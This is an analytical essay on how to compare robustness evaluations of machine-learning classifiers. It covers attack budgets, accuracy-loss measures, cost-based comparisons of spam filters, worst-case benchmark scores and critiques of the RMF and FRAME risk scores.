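The easiest comparison varies one thing and keeps everything else fixed. In the SpamBayes experiment, for example, the dictionary attacks all used 1% of the training data and differed only in their word lists. The budgets share a unit, so the evaluator doesn't have to convert them. This is also true when two classifiers face the same kind of attack with the same budget.

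Running identical attack code on two classifiers can be unfair to one of them. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) split well-known evasion attacks into components, such as the loss and the rule for choosing each step, and recombined them into 576 attacks. It ranked them on seven data sets, on both ordinary and adversarially trained models. For one kind of budget on MNIST, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 on the adversarially trained one. An evaluator who used one of those ten on both models would make the second look much more robust than it is. The evaluator should keep the budget fixed and look for the strongest attack on each classifier separately.

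Comparing whole security evaluation curves allows a stronger conclusion than comparing results at a single budget. If one classifier does better at every budget, the evaluator doesn't have to decide which budget is realistic. Likewise, if classifier X beats classifier Y at every evasion budget and every poisoning budget, X is the better choice against both attacks, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many poisoned samples are equivalent to changing one pixel.

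When the curves cross, people often compare the areas under them, but an area gives every budget in the range the same weight, so the result can depend on where the evaluator ends the range. Suppose classifier X starts at 95% accuracy and loses 5 points for each step of pixel change, while classifier Y starts at 85% and loses 2. X is more accurate up to a budget of about 3.3 steps, and Y is more accurate after that. Over budgets from 0 to 6, X averages 80% and Y averages 79%, but over budgets from 0 to 8, X averages 75% and Y averages 77%.

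Comparing attacks by a single endpoint can be even more misleading. Sheatsley and colleagues also ranked attacks by the budget they needed to push accuracy on MNIST below 1%. DeepFool and FAB never reached that threshold and so counted as failures, although both had made accuracy collapse with almost no change to the images.

### Points lost, share lost and distance from chance

The vertical axis needs a common scale too. With *c* for clean accuracy, *a* for accuracy under attack and *g* for the accuracy of guessing, three measures are in use or easy to justify:

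- points lost, *c* − *a*;
- relative loss, (*c* − *a*)/*c*, the share of correct answers that the attack destroys;
- loss scaled to chance, (*c* − *a*)/(*c* − *g*), the share of the classifier's advantage over guessing that the attack destroys.

They can disagree completely. In this invented example there are two equally common classes, so guessing gets 50%.

| Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Points lost | Relative loss | Loss scaled to chance |
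|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 54% | 6 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Q | 80% | 73% | 7 | 8.8% | 23.3% |
| R | 98% | 89% | 9 | 9.2% | 18.8% |

P loses the fewest points, mainly because its accuracy was already low before the attack. Q has the smallest relative loss, and R has the smallest loss scaled to chance. R also classifies by far the most images correctly under attack, which is probably what its users care about.

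The order of real scores can reverse in the same way. RobustBench's leading ℓ∞ model for CIFAR-10 loses more accuracy points than its leading model for ImageNet, but a smaller share of its correct answers (19.6% against 21.2%). Dividing the loss by accuracy above chance reverses the order again (21.9% against 21.2%), because guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The attack budgets also differ (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet), so none of these numbers shows which model is more robust.

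Scaling accuracy to chance doesn't work when one class is rare. If 1% of inputs are malicious, a program that accepts everything is 99% accurate, and many useful detectors are less accurate than that.

I would treat the clean and attacked scores as the result and any of these ratios as commentary on it.

### Effort for the same damage

An evaluator can compare attacks by the effort each needs to cause a given amount of damage, rather than fixing the budgets and comparing the damage. This requires a common unit of effort, and money is the obvious candidate.

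Which attack is cheaper can depend on how many messages the attacker sends. Suppose a spammer could get half of all messages through a filter either by disguising each one, at 0.2 cents per message, or by poisoning the filter once for $300. Disguising costs $100 for 50,000 messages and $2,000 for a million. Poisoning is therefore cheaper for campaigns of more than 150,000 messages, provided the engineers don't retrain the filter on clean data before the spammer has sent that many.

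Sheatsley and colleagues combined two kinds of effort in one budget:

*B* = distortion + *θ* × computing time.

Here *θ* is the weight given to search time relative to distortion of the input. If one attack needs a distortion of 0.10 and 0.30 units of time, and another needs 0.25 and 0.05, the first has the lower total when time is ignored (*θ* = 0), and the second has the lower total once *θ* exceeds 0.6. The appropriate weight depends on the attacker, so Sheatsley and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2. On MNIST, the choice hardly affected the ranking of attacks that limit the largest change to a pixel, but giving time any weight at all greatly changed the ranking of attacks that limit the number of changed pixels.

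No single attack was best at every budget. The rankings also changed with the distortion measure, even though all of these were evasion attacks, so I doubt there is a general way to equate an amount of evasion with an amount of poisoning.

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to express an attacker's effort as one number, following an international standard for measuring information security, but concluded that they could not. They report steps, time and computing resources separately, alongside a score for the damage. In their test, a backdoor attack on a classifier of German road signs took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, and used 9% of a processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

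Keeping these figures separate was the right decision, but the individual figures are also unreliable. The step count depends on how finely one divides the work. The time includes training the victim's network, which the victim would have to do anyway. The attacker in this test poisoned half of the training data, but none of the figures include the effort of getting the poisoned data into the training set.

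### Expected cost for two filters

The cost of the classifier's mistakes is a natural common unit for defenders. Barreno and colleagues use it to score their game between attacker and defender. They assign a cost to each combination of input, true label and prediction, then add the costs over all inputs to get the defender's loss. This total can cover both integrity and availability attacks.

In a hypothetical example, two filters, A and B, each check 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are malicious. Accepting a malicious input costs 100 and blocking a legitimate one costs 1. On clean inputs, A misses 5 of the 100 malicious inputs and blocks 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so its cost is 5 × 100 + 99 × 1 = 599. The table shows the false negative rate (FN), the false positive rate (FP) and the cost in each condition.

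| Condition | A: FN | A: FP | A: cost | B: FN | B: FP | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 1% | 599 | 8% | 1.5% | 948.5 |
| Evasion | 60% | 1% | 6,099 | 30% | 1.5% | 3,148.5 |
| Poisoning | 5% | 30% | 3,470 | 8% | 60% | 6,740 |

At these budgets, A is more vulnerable to evasion, which raises its cost by 5,500, compared with 2,871 for poisoning. B is more vulnerable to poisoning, which raises its cost by 5,791.5, compared with 2,200 for evasion. Comparing the attacks by accuracy would give the wrong answer for A, because its accuracy falls by only 0.55 points under evasion but by 28.71 under poisoning.

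Costs also show whether a filter is still worth running. Blocking everything would cost 9,900 and accepting everything 10,000. Both filters cost less than either rule in every condition, though B's cost under poisoning reaches 68% of the cost of blocking everything.

A is cheaper without an attack and under poisoning, and B is cheaper under evasion. To choose between them, the engineers need to know how often each condition occurs. If evasion is present for a share *q* of the time and poisoning never occurs, the expected costs are

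A: 599 + 5,500*q*, and B: 948.5 + 2,200*q*.

The two are equal at *q* = 349.5/3,300, or about 10.6%. B is the better filter if evasion is more common than that.

Poisoning moves the threshold. If it is present for a share *r* of the time, and the two attacks never coincide, B wins only when

*q* > 0.106 + 0.885*r*.

With poisoning 10% of the time, evasion has to be present more than 19.4% of the time before B pays off.

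A has the lower worst-case cost, at 6,099 against 6,740 for B. A's worst case consists almost entirely of missed attacks and B's of blocked legitimate inputs, so this ranking depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If accepting a malicious input cost more than about 112 instead of 100, B would have the lower worst case, and few companies know that cost to within 12%. Comparing ratios would also reverse the ranking, since A's cost rises to as much as 10.2 times its clean cost and B's to only 7.1 times, but B's ratio is lower partly because its clean cost is higher.

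### When attackers respond to the defence

The obvious objection to expected cost is that nobody knows the attack frequencies *q* and *r*. Past records, where they exist, are a weak guide because the frequencies depend on the defence. In the game that Barreno and colleagues describe, the attacker moves after the defender. If a company installs B because it has seen a lot of evasion, its attackers may turn to poisoning.

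How often attackers use a particular attack can also depend on which filter the company chooses. If evasion is present 10% of the time with either filter, A costs 1,149 and B costs 1,168.5, so A is slightly better. But evasion works twice as often against A, so attackers have more reason to try it there. If they use it 20% of the time against A and 10% against B, A costs 1,699 and B still costs 1,168.5, so B is better.

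Using the worst case avoids the need for frequencies, but it assumes that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. Barreno and colleagues make a similar assumption for simplicity, that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, and note that their arguments don't depend on it. Real attackers have specific goals. A spammer whose mail B blocks gains nothing from poisoning B so that it blocks other people's mail, though a competitor might. If the company has no such enemy, it will probably never incur the cost of 6,740.

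I don't think the objection defeats the calculation, but it is a reason to report a break-even point instead of a single expected cost, which hides the guess about frequencies. The engineers then have to judge only whether evasion will be present more or less than about a tenth of the time. They should judge this separately for each filter, since the attackers will know or find out which one they are facing.

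### The worst attack in a large set

A table is enough to compare two attacks, but larger comparisons can include many more. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison of the kind described here, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, made up of nine types of evasion at 20 strengths each. The types include perturbations with ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ budgets, colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic warping and changes to the way JPEG compression encodes the image.

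These attacks have no common unit, so Dai and colleagues built a scale out of what a defence can achieve. For each attack *P* they trained a ResNet-18 specifically to resist it and recorded its accuracy under that attack, acc\*(*P*). The competitiveness ratio of a model *h* is

*CR*(*h*, *P*) = 100 × acc(*h*, *P*) / acc\*(*P*).

Suppose a model gets 60% accuracy under a colour shift, where the specialist gets 80%, and 24% under a warping attack, where the specialist gets 30%. Its ratios are 75 and 80, so it comes closer to the specialist's accuracy under warping, even though its raw accuracy there is much lower.

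The same idea gives a rough way to match budgets, because two attacks can count as equally difficult if their specialists have equally low accuracy. Dai and colleagues measure attack strength this way. The scale depends on the specialists' accuracy, so a better training method or a larger network would change it. A model can score above 100 if it beats the ResNet-18.

The best model's average score across the attacks was 67.76. When Dai and colleagues instead scored each model by its lowest ratio, the best score was 3.30. The model with that score was at most 3.3% accurate under at least one attack, since the specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%. Random guessing among ten classes would be 10% accurate under any attack.

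Different models also lead on the two scores. The top three by worst-case score ranked fourth to sixth by average score, and they had the lowest clean accuracy of all 16 models, at around 72%. The model with the best average score had a clean accuracy of 88.87%. This fits Barreno and colleagues' warning that making an algorithm more robust to the worst attacks generally makes it less effective on average, though 16 models are too few to establish a rule.

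Some changes to training raised the average score without improving the worst case. In a separate experiment with smaller tests, a million extra synthetic training images raised the average to 69.14 and left the worst case about the same. Training for longer raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the models got worse against elastic warping while improving against every other attack.

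These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the benchmark covers only CIFAR-10. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a milder version of the pattern for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, most of them also several years old. Their robust accuracy was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ scores on average over several types of budget, and 23.5 points below for the worst type. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but in the results that gap is 11.2 points. The paper is a single-author preprint, so I would not put much weight on the exact values.

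A model that holds up well on average can also hold up well in the worst case. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 comparison of many image models, found this for a family called DINOv2. The most damaging attack always came from one of two groups of geometric patterns, and the same pattern tended to be the worst for all the models in a family. If this holds more widely, an evaluator could find the worst attack on one model and try it first on the rest of its family.

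As with robust accuracy, adding attacks to the list can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so scores from different lists aren't comparable. An average also depends on the list, because including two variants of a JPEG attack counts that attack twice.

Dai and colleagues use the single attack that is most effective over the whole test set. An attacker who can choose a different attack for each image may do far more damage, if the attacks fool the classifier on different images.

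### Attacks that the defence did not train on

The worst-case scores are low partly because none of the 16 models had trained on all the attacks in the test. The three models with the best worst-case scores had seen between 0.55% and 11.6% of them in training. Dai and colleagues distinguish three situations, in which the defender knows all, some, or none of the attacks that will occur. Most published robust accuracies belong to the first, because engineers train against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and then test with the same budget.

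Comparing two classifiers is unfair if only one was trained on the test attack, unless the evaluator wants to measure how much that training helps. The report should state which attacks each classifier was trained on.

For security software, an "unseen" attack can be an entirely new kind of attack, which is a bigger change than a new way of altering an image. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compares two tests of four intrusion detectors. In the first, the attacker slightly alters traffic from known families of attack. In the second, the researchers leave a whole family out of the training data and measure how much of it the detector catches. Both tests set the threshold so that 1% of legitimate traffic raises an alarm.

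| Detector | Detection of altered known attacks minus detection of unseen families |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 23.5 points |
| XGBoost (another ensemble of decision trees) | 59.5 points |
| 1D-CNN (a convolutional network) | 65.0 points |
| FT-Transformer (a neural network for tables of features) | 71.8 points |

The first figure in each subtraction is already the worst result across the alterations tested, within a limited budget. A detector can therefore withstand every small alteration in the test and still miss most of a new family. The robust score was only a rough guide even to which detector would do better on new families.

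The two tests measure different abilities, so I don't read this as a failure of robustness testing. But an attacker can switch to a new kind of intrusion at least as easily as disguise an old one, and an evaluator who reports only the first test leaves that option out. The results come from five training runs per detector on one network traffic data set with six attack families, so the size of the gap may well differ elsewhere.

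### Risk scores that combine attack types

Managers often want one number for each attack, or one for the whole system. Both attempts considered here produce such a number by adding or multiplying quantities that don't belong on the same scale.

Schröder and Breier's damage score subtracts each of four measures from 1 and adds the results. Under the backdoor attack, accuracy was 0.06, precision 0.02, recall 0.02 and F₁ 0.01, which gives 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89. They report 4.62, which can't be right because the maximum is 4. Even the correct sum would be hard to use, because all four measures reflect the same wrong answers, so it counts one kind of harm four times. It also ignores delay and the difference in severity between false negatives and false positives.

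FRAME, by Shapira and colleagues, is more ambitious. It ranks evasion, poisoning, latency and privacy attacks on one scale from 0 to 10. For an attack that works only digitally, the score is

10 × feasibility × success rate × impact.

Feasibility comes from the system owner's answers to a questionnaire, the success rate from published papers on similar systems, and the impact from the owner's view of how serious each kind of harm would be. Asking about feasibility is an improvement on ranking attacks by their success in the laboratory, but the way these parts are calculated is a problem.

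FRAME calculates feasibility by multiplying the relevant answers, taking the logarithm, and rescaling the results so that the least feasible attack on the list scores 0 and the most feasible scores 1. An attack's score therefore depends on the other attacks on the list. For example, three attacks with raw values of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 score 1, 0.5 and 0 after rescaling. Adding a fourth, nearly impossible attack with a raw value of 0.00005 raises the second attack's score to 0.75 and the third's to 0.5, although neither has become any easier.

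The impact formula appears to contain a misprint. It subtracts each harm's severity from 1 and multiplies the results, so an attack with one harm of severity 0.9 gets an impact of 0.1. But the accompanying text describes a score that rises with severity. Subtracting the product from 1 would fix this, and may be what the software does.

A deeper problem is that the success rates come from papers with different budgets, data and definitions of success. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that such rates can fall a long way when attacks are tested under the same conditions. A language model extracted the rates from the papers, and the average accuracy score was 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. Over 80% of the records are about integrity attacks and 4% are about availability, so a latency attack may get its score from very few experiments.

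Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems. Three specialists rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average, and the system owners agreed with the rankings. This is some evidence that the rankings are sensible, but the specialists gave their ratings after seeing FRAME's output, which may have swayed them, and nobody compared the scores with real attacks. I would use such a ranking to decide which attacks to simulate first, but not to conclude that an attack scoring 6 is twice as dangerous as one scoring 3.

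The scores are least convincing when they are adjusted for a defence. For a system that ranks customer reviews, the top evasion attack scored 5.984. Shapira and colleagues then assumed that adversarial training would reduce its success rate to 30%, and multiplied the score by 0.3 to get 1.795. But the original score already included a success rate. If that rate had been 60%, a fall to 30% should have halved the score instead of cutting it by 70%.

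The other scores did not change, so a latency attack with a score of 2.849 became the top risk. Keeping those scores the same assumes that attackers will not change tactics. Someone who can no longer push a fake review up the list by rewording it may try to poison the training data instead, and FRAME would not show an increase in that risk unless the owner filled in the questionnaire again to account for this.
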